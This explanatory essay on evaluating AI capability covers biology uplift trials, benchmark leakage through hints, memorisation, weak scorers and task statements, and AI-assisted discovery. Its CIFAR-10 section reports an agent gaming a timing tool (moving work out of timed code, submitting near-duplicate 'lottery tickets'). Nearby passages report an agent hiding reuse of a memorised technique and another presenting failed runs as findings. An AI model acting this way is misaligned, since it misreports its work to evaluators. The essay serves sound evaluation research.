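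Another exercise in the same system card points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams had a plant disease specialist and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other teams beat one of them on every measure. The model seems to have replaced much of the missing specialist knowledge. But every team included a trained biologist, and no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how a novice would do or how much the model added. (Randomised trials address the second problem.)

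Open-ended exercises like these are expensive and depend on a few people's judgement. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's ability to replace scarce specialists may rest on fewer than ten experts, three of them in chemistry. The reviewers agree with the conclusion but want more experts and new automated tests.

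Such a test could treat the plan as a hint and vary how much of it the model gets, as the cyber benchmarks do with descriptions of a flaw. At one level, the model would get only a harmless research goal. At the next, it would also get an expert's list of the questions to answer, which an ordinary question set already supplies. The same graders would score the finished plans from both levels, and the difference in scores would show how much the list helped.

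## In trials with people, what did the AI add?

A randomised uplift trial estimates how much an AI adds to what people could do without it. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds, often novices, and use chance to decide who gets the AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the AI. Chance tends to balance skill and motivation between the two groups, or arms, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which a trial may not find.)

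The AI is only one of several sources of information in such a trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest laboratory trial so far, which the research group Active Site ran in 2025. Its participants could draw on the following:

| Source | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Task sheet | Goals and pass marks, no instructions | The same |
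| Own knowledge | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory work | The same |
| Four-hour course on using AI models | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | Yes, without AI tools | Yes |
| AI models | No | Current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |

Participants in both arms took the same course on using AI models, but only those in one arm could apply it. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and the training.

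### Planning on paper

Two studies from January 2024, now of historical interest, found little uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial in which 50 biologists and 50 students researched and wrote answers to five questions. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

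The biologists gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, and some students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards. The biologists' larger gain therefore does not show that experts benefit more from a model.

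*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) studied teams that planned a hypothetical attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts 15 teams in its review of earlier trials. According to the certification company AI CERTs, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

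Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 gave a less reassuring result. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group, which had basic internet resources, scored 25% ± 13%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times as much. A third group, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42% ± 11%. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

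Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, and the trial could not have reached the upper threshold.

It could not settle the lower one either. If the ±13 points are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.7. If they are margins of error for the averages, the range is wider. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the higher risk level, which seems right. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with such a trial.

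### At the laboratory bench

Carrying out a plan takes more skills than writing it. Before Active Site's trial, trials in real laboratories had been tiny. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, had ten people. Active Site recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that model the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The task sheet contained no instructions on how to do the tasks, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

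The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) managed this, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Other measures favoured the AI arm. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet arm, and they did so about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI arm reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure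 they had registered in advance.

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what good technique looks like. Another explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice, even on steps that required no manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues show this from the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026).

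In one task, participants first had to work out which materials to combine. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them completed the task. Their success rate at the hands-on stage was 12/29, or 41%, compared with the 12/56, or 21%, implied by the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have reached 41% even with the right materials and method. Still, missing manual skill explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

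### At the computer

Novices gained far more on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants used either the internet without AI or the internet plus several leading models of mid-2025. The 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one coding task each, in a randomly assigned condition. The other ten answered many written questions and switched conditions from one task to the next in a fixed order, so only part of the study is a randomised trial.

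Zhang and colleagues report that novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average of about 22%.

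The study also tested the models without a person, and they often scored higher than novices using models. On a set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices therefore missed many right answers that the models could have given them. Most of them tried to check the models' answers, but a novice may be unable to tell which ones to reject.

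On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This may show that people and models can achieve more together. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted online in full, so the researchers stopped using the exam early. Published answers could still explain some of the lead.

The models gave no measurable uplift on one task, a long virology design problem. The internet arm scored 58.2% and the AI arm 53.4%. Unusually, both arms had received the research paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this turned the task from finding the right paper into interpreting it, leaving the models less to contribute. That is plausible, but the study included only one such problem, with about 15 participants. Running the same problem without the paper would test the explanation.

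### Why shared information does not cancel

The value of a hint depends on what the solver already has, so information given to both arms may not cancel out of the comparison, as it would if each source added a fixed number of points to the score. A task sheet can replace the model's help, as the research paper may have done. It can also make the model more useful, for example by using technical terms that the model can explain but people in the internet arm cannot follow.

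Suppose a task requires novices to find a procedure and then carry it out. With the internet alone, 30% of them find it, and 90% of those carry it out. With the internet and the AI, 80% find it, and 95% of those carry it out. The researchers can give them a sheet that states only the goal, or one that contains the full procedure.

| Task sheet | Internet arm | AI arm | Difference | People needed per arm |
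|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% | 49 points | About 12 |
| Full procedure | 90% | 95% | 5 points | About 430 |

(The last column assumes the same error rates as the earlier sample-size calculations.) The detailed sheet supplies most of what the AI would have contributed, and it raises both arms so close to 100% that there is little room to measure the rest of the AI's contribution (a ceiling effect). A trial with 75 people per arm would probably miss the 5-point difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the AI doesn't help someone who has only a goal.

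A task that is too hard also hides uplift. Imagine a task with eight hurdles, where a novice has a 50% chance of passing each one using the internet and a 65% chance using the AI. The chance of passing all eight is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, in the internet arm and 0.65⁸, or 3.2%, in the AI arm, so the AI makes success about eight times as likely. But with 75 people per arm, the researchers should expect only about 0.3 successes in the internet arm and 2.4 in the AI arm. They might well see none and two, which is too small a difference to show that the AI helped. If they also recorded how many people passed the first three hurdles, they would expect about 9 in the internet arm and 21 in the AI arm.

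Active Site's main measure was close to this floor, with nine successes among 153 people. Its researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet arm, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The clearest sign of uplift came from the cell task, where about half of the internet arm succeeded, so scores could rise or fall.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the trial's conditions were deliberately very challenging. A bare task sheet suits the question of whether a novice can manage without an expert, and a more detailed one would have answered a different question. Recording intermediate steps keeps the task realistic and still gives the trial a chance of detecting partial help. A larger pilot would also have helped by showing in advance how few people would finish.

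### What should the control group have?

The right comparison group depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | What the control group should have |
|---|---|
| How much can a person do with this model that they could not do unaided? | Only the task sheet |
| How much have AI models added to older sources? | The internet, with AI blocked |
| How much would releasing this model add? | The internet and the models already available |

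Measured uplift is usually largest when the control group has only the task sheet, because the comparison credits the model with everything participants could have found with a search engine. This comparison can be useful in education, but it exaggerates how much danger the model adds when someone already has internet access.

Most safety trials therefore block AI and allow the internet, but this is becoming harder to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that websites increasingly contain text written by it. Participants can also use a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network and banned study outside the laboratory, yet four people in the internet arm reported occasional AI use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. An internet-only arm also becomes less realistic as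 more people use AI, though it remains a useful fixed baseline for measuring AI's total effect.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should care more about what it adds to existing models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which people used a model to write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, a summary of the card, reports that people averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.5. None of them produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview appears to have helped more than its predecessors, but people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced, so a difference of about one failure may be noise.

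Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large total gain. If five successive releases each multiply success by 1.4, none of them looks alarming, but together they multiply it by more than 5. A trial with three arms (internet without AI, internet with older models, and internet with the new model) would measure both the latest gain and the total.

### Separating the model's knowledge from its guidance

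A trial with two arms shows how much the AI helped but not how. The model may have supplied facts that a printed page could have supplied equally well, or it may have guided the person by answering questions and spotting mistakes. Two more arms would help to tell these apart. In one, people get the internet and the key facts on paper but no AI. In the other, the model attempts the task alone. Here are some invented results for a written task:

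| Arm | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet | 10% |
| Internet and key facts on paper | 35% |
| Internet and AI | 50% |
| AI alone | 60% |

The AI raised the success rate by 40 points. Paper alone achieved 25 of these, so knowledge could account for more than half of the uplift, and the other 15 points suggest that guidance mattered too. People with the AI did 10 points worse than the AI alone, so they must sometimes have ignored or spoiled its good answers. (As with hints to agents, these differences are not fixed shares. A fifth arm with both the paper and the AI would show how far the two overlap.)

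The distinction affects how much removing dangerous facts from a model's training data would reduce its uplift. If the paper arm had reached 50%, removing them might eliminate most of the uplift, at least for people who could not find the facts elsewhere. If it had reached only 12%, a model with little knowledge of its own might still be a dangerous assistant to someone who had the right documents.

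Choosing the facts for the paper arm is hard because knowing which facts matter is part of an expert's skill. A perfect one-page summary might help more than the model could. The researchers could instead give the paper arm a printout of the model's first answer to the task sheet and allow no further questions. Any advantage of the AI arm would come from the rest of the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues' study had a model-only arm, and its virology design problem was in effect a facts-on-paper arm, though without a matching group that lacked the paper. In a trial outside biology, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training for data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve independently. These consultants outscored the control group but did not match expert data scientists.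 Since the model could not do the tasks alone, the consultants must have contributed something. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they answered technical questions no better than the control group, so the help had worked only while they had it. A trial can check for this with a short test at the end.

Models cannot do bench work alone, at least in an ordinary laboratory, but a skilled technician could roughly stand in for one by following its instructions exactly on a harmless task. If the technician failed, the instructions would be the likely cause. If the technician succeeded where novices with the same instructions failed, the novices probably lacked manual skill.

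### Small samples, unpractised users and old models

Most of these trials are too small, as critics say, but a trial that cannot measure an effect precisely may still rule out a very large one. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper limit of 2.62 in the 2025 trial makes a fivefold uplift from the models of that time unlikely. It does not rule out smaller effects, and OpenAI warned in 2024 against treating a lack of statistical significance as proof of safety. The usual statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm.

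Larger trials may be more affordable than they sound. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench. He thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is the greater obstacle.

Another objection is that participants use the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. The gap between novices and models in Zhang and colleagues' study supports the objection more directly.

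Participants' clumsy use of the AI should count in an estimate of what a typical novice could do today. A trial meant to estimate what a determined person could do after months of practice should include an arm with much longer training, so that clumsy use doesn't distort the result.

The last objection is that the models are out of date before anyone reads the results. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which nobody can do once people have downloaded an open model.

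Old transcripts can partly make up for the delay. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with poorly written questions. The researchers therefore expect future trials to find more uplift. But the person's side of a transcript is fixed. A novice who had received the right advice would have gone on to new steps and asked new questions, and only another trial can show how many novices would then have finished the work.

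## Do research and coding agents work out the method or follow one they were given?

The novices in the laboratory trials had to find a procedure and then carry it out. Machine-learning research involves the same two steps. An evaluator can test the second step on its own, without recruiting anyone, by giving an agent a known improvement and checking whether the agent can make it work. The result matters for forecasts about AI systems that build better AI systems, because an agent that can only carry out ideas still needs somebody to supply them.

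*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns a public competition into such a test. Entrants race to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to a fixed prediction error on one machine with eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 and published the code for each of 21 successive records.

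The benchmark has 19 tasks, each covering the step from one record to the next. The agent starts with the old record's program and tries to make it faster. It may also get a hint about what the next record changed, in the form of pseudocode (an informal outline of the program), a description in prose or a short paper. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record).

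If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 8 and the agent's program takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the improvement. An agent that returns the old program unchanged scores zero.

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table shows the shares recovered with hints, averaged over the five scaffolds that Zhao and colleagues tried.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
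|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 9% | 18% | 23% |

An agent with all three hints has been told what to change and roughly what code to write. If it had lacked only the idea, it should have recovered nearly all of the speed-up. The best combination of model, scaffold and hints recovered 46%, so implementing a known idea was also a large obstacle. Pseudocode helped o3-mini about twice as much as prose did, which suggests that much of the difficulty was turning a description into working code.

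Extra information sometimes lowered scores, so an evaluator can't assume that a longer hint helps more. Adding the prose description to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in all five scaffolds. One record depended on a software module that was probably too new to be in the models' training data, so Zhao and colleagues provided its documentation. The share recovered on that record then fell slightly, from 10% to 6% for o3-mini and from 9% to 7% for R1.

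The old record's program is also a hint, since it contains every earlier improvement in working order. To remove it, Zhao and colleagues had o3-mini build on its own previous program instead, with all three hints at each step. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it had recovered about 60% of that second speed-up. (Tests that start an agent at a milestone supply the same kind of help.)

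An agent can make a program faster without using the method in the hint, so Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's code resembled the human solution. They found a modest correlation between this resemblance and the speed-up. The correlation was stronger with more detailed hints, as one would expect if the agents were following them.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes hints optional on 20 research tasks, with a possible penalty for taking one. Optional hints resemble ordinary work more closely, but the agents that take a hint may be the ones that were struggling, so comparing them with the rest would understate how much the hint helps.

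### Inventing the method, remembering it or reading it

The models in the speedrunning study are long out of date. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had not seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

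Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that part seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance.

Newer models, released before Epoch AI had finished, appeared to have memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its write-up, but the log shows that it searched the code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these agents matched the original result.

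The comparison between Sol and Astra changes both the model and the information it had, so it can't show how much the memory helped. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper is cleaner. Fable 5's failure with the paper is consistent with the speedrunning results, where the agent also had the idea but could not fully implement it. But this result covers only one technique, and another might have been easier to implement from its description.

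### Finding the faulty file without the code

Coding benchmarks can supply part of the method less openly. SWE-bench, from which the problems in SWE-bench Verified were selected, uses real bugs from popular open-source projects. The agent gets the project's code and the issue, which is the written report of the bug. Hidden tests then check the repair.

An agent normally has to explore the code to find the file that needs changing. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file from the issue alone. Models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 53% of the time on bugs from projects outside the benchmark.

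The 53% suggests that issues often reveal which file is at fault, for instance by quoting an error message or naming a function. The other 23 points look like memory, either of particular repairs or of how the projects are organised. Only knowledge of the projects is a real ability, and it could explain the difference, because the projects in SWE-bench are among the most widely read code in the world and a programmer who knew how they were organised would also guess well.

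*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a test of whether a model remembers a particular problem. Experts split each issue into pieces and order them from general to specific. The model first sees only the problem's identifier and a few general pieces, then gets more each round. After every round, the experts check whether its output contains details of the problem that they have not yet given it. A correct detail in the first round is much better evidence of memory than one that appears when the issue is nearly complete, because by then the model could have inferred it.

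Sometimes the issue already contains the repair. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the successes of an agent built on GPT-4 and found that in about a third of them, the solution was in the issue or the comments below it. Excluding these and the repairs that passed only because the tests were weak cut the agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. An agent that can apply a suggested repair is useful, but the 12.5% rate is weak evidence of how well it would do without one.

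*SWE-Bench+* also found that 94% of the problems predated the training cutoffs of the models being tested on them. In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably measured frontier coding ability. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

These two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test requires a function name that appears in the published repair but not in the issue. An agent that works out its own repair will choose another name and fail, while an agent that remembers the published repair will pass. As scores on such a benchmark approach 100%, they are increasingly evidence that agents remember published repairs rather than work out their own.

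### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for finding faults of this kind. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent that has the ability in question, and whether the scorer passes an agent only if it has solved the task. Running a null agent is an easy way to check both.

Their best-known example is a benchmark in which the agent works in customer service for an airline. The scorer mainly compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, and in those tasks the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, and it scored 38% on the whole benchmark.

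An agent that scores 50% on this benchmark is therefore only 12 points better than one that does nothing. That difference may understate its ability, because it may have read the rules and refused the forbidden requests for the right reason, which the scorer can't distinguish from silence. A contrast set that pairs each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one would solve this, because an agent that does nothing would then score zero and one that understands the rules would lose no points.

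No single null agent works for every benchmark. Sending an empty reply exposes the fault in the airline tasks, but AISLE's test of vulnerability detection needed an agent that always answers "vulnerable", and the biology questions needed one that always picks the longest option. An evaluator has to consider which trivial behaviour each scorer might reward.

### The scorer as a source of information

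A correct scorer can still leak the answer through repeated feedback, the hot-and-cold effect described at the start. For example, a test of 100 yes-or-no questions might report the total score after each submission. An agent that understands none of the questions can guess every answer, note its score, change one answer and submit again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer to that question is right, so the agent can learn one more answer with each further submission.

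| Scored submissions allowed | Average score on these questions | Average score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 55% | 50% |
| 51 | 75% | 50% |
| 101 | 100% | 50% |

The table suggests two ways to measure what the feedback contributes. An evaluator can vary the limit on submissions and see how much the score changes. Or they can let the agent submit freely, then freeze its final answer or method and score it on a hidden test that gave no feedback. Machine learning competitions have long done this by ranking entrants on data that the public leaderboard didn't use.

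When scores are noisy, an agent can improve its best score by resubmitting the same work. Suppose a program takes 2.00 seconds on average, and measurements have a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds. The best of 100 measurements will be about 2.5 standard deviations faster than the average, or 1.95 seconds. An evaluator who records the best score will see a 2.5% improvement that doesn't exist. Measuring the program again would reveal this, as long as the evaluator doesn't keep only the best of the new measurements.

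Something close to this happened in a competition to train an image classifier quickly. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes giving three models the task of reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in the least time on one processor. The agents could submit programs to a timing tool hundreds of times, and their best result counted. By the end, Claude Fable 5 had improved on the record by 22.0% according to the tool. Fulcrum then audited Fable's best run, removed the changes that only affected the measurement and timed the program 200 times. The remaining improvement was 7.6%. (The 22.0% summarises several runs, so the difference between the figures isn't an exact measure of the distortion.)

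Some of Fable's changes moved work out of the timed part of the program. Another made the program pause for a minute before timing began so the processor could cool. Fable also noticed that some machines were faster than others. The tool pooled the results of identical programs, so in one run Fable submitted trivially different copies, which it called "risk-free lottery tickets". Much of this began after Fable had declared its work complete and the scaffold told it to keep improving, so that instruction also affected the result.

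The starting program also matters when comparing percentage improvements. Fable's 22.0% was the smallest of the three, but it started from the record of 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on that program, and Fulcrum gave them an older one that took 2.59 seconds and left more room for improvement. They improved their times by 22.9% and 23.4%, according to the tool.

Starting all three models from the same easier point would not have solved the problem, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised the whole 2.59-second program and Fable had memorised the whole 1.98-second one. A model given a basic program could write out the record from memory. The same could happen in any new run of the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built. The low scores without hints in 2025 suggested that the models tested then had not memorised the records, but newer models may have.

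Fable's real improvement came mostly from training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. People had used this technique for years on a larger image dataset, but the public CIFAR-10 programs didn't use it, so Fable recalled the idea and worked out that it would help here. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea in one run but never tried it, because it wrongly believed that an existing program already used it. Fable's knowledge counts as capability under the test suggested earlier for memory, since it helped with a problem whose answer nobody had published.

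Using feedback is also a normal part of research, since an engineer who wants a faster program tries changes and times them. But a reader may take the result of a long search as a sign of understanding, so evaluators should report the number of submissions along with the budget.

### What a precise task statement gives away

Even a test with no leaks and a sound scorer tells the agent what to do and what will count as success. Many claims about autonomous AI rest on tests of this kind. METR summarises an agent's results as a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines in terms of human work. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the human time rises. The curve has roughly the form

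P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls and h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. With h at 4 hours and β at 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. It is not the time an agent can work unattended, as METR (2026) has had to point out, and it can be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

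The figures have grown quickly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months.

METR designs its main tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified". An engineer whose manager complains that training is too slow might spend two days discovering that the program wastes most of its time loading data, and one day writing a faster loader. A benchmark task based on this work would probably be to make the loader twice as fast without changing its output. The task description would supply what the engineer learned in the first two days, leaving the agent only the third day's work. An agent could have a time horizon far above eight hours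 on such tasks and still be unable to find out why training was slow.

Some evidence suggests that agents depend on this help. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results looked much worse when people judged the whole work than when a program checked it. The November report therefore includes tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks.

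The missing specification may explain only part of the gap. Developers train models intensively on problems that a program can check, so models would probably be better at those problems even if every task statement were equally vague. To separate the effects of specification and training, an evaluator would have to keep the task the same and change only the statement.

The help is also difficult to convert into hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A task statement that saves a person 90% of the time may therefore hardly help an agent if it shortens the task from 30 minutes to 3, but may help a great deal if it shortens the task from 5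 hours to 30 minutes.

### Work without a scorer

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standard they would expect of an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

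In one example of poor judgement, Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its program worked, so a scorer that checked only whether the experiment ran would have passed it. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI add that the 65% may come from the easier criteria, and that a person who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it.

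*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

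The models' reliance on first attempts contrasts sharply with the CIFAR-10 runs, where agents kept revising their programs until the budget ran out. In those runs, a tool returned a score after every submission and the scaffold prompted the agents to continue. A research plan has no such score, so the agent has to judge whether its work is good enough. An ordinary benchmark's scorer may remove the need for that judgment. However, some of the models' failures may come from lacking context that Epoch AI's staff have and that is hard to put in a task description, such as what their readers already understand.

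Human workers also receive specifications, such as a programmer's ticket or a supervisor's plan for a research assistant, which is a fair reply to much of the above. In most cases, METR gives the people it tests the same instructions as the agents, so neither group has an information advantage. METR thinks professionals in their usual jobs would finish sooner than the people it timed, because they would already know the project.

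The reply holds for delegated work, because a test with a precise task statement resembles the job. It doesn't support the claim that AI could run a research programme alone, since someone has to specify the tasks. The trials with novices also showed that giving both sides the same information doesn't make it equally useful to both. If agents gain more than people do from a precise statement, a test that uses only precise statements will overstate how close agents come to people on vaguer work.

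## When is a scientific discovery by an AI independent?

An AI that solves a problem nobody has solved before can't have copied the solution, but it may have had a lot of help. Published papers can contain most of the steps in the solution. People usually choose the problem, often suggest an approach, and sometimes pick the one good attempt from many. So even when a result is new, scientists can disagree about how much of it the AI discovered and how much it recognised or reproduced.

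Google's AI co-scientist became an early case in the debate over whether an AI's discovery is independent in February 2025. It is a system of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose, criticise and revise hypotheses and rank them in a tournament.

### A hypothesis about stolen tails

A group at Imperial College London led by José Penadés studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA in the chromosomes of bacteria that spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages have few hosts, but the same cf-PICIs appear in quite different species. After years of experiments, the group found that cf-PICIs build their own shells and join them to tails from many different phages, which lets them enter the different bacteria those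 tails fit.

Before publishing this, the group tested Co-scientist by asking it why cf-PICIs, "but not other types of PICIs or satellites", are easily found in different species. (Satellites are elements that need a virus in order to spread.) Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reproduces the request. Within days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

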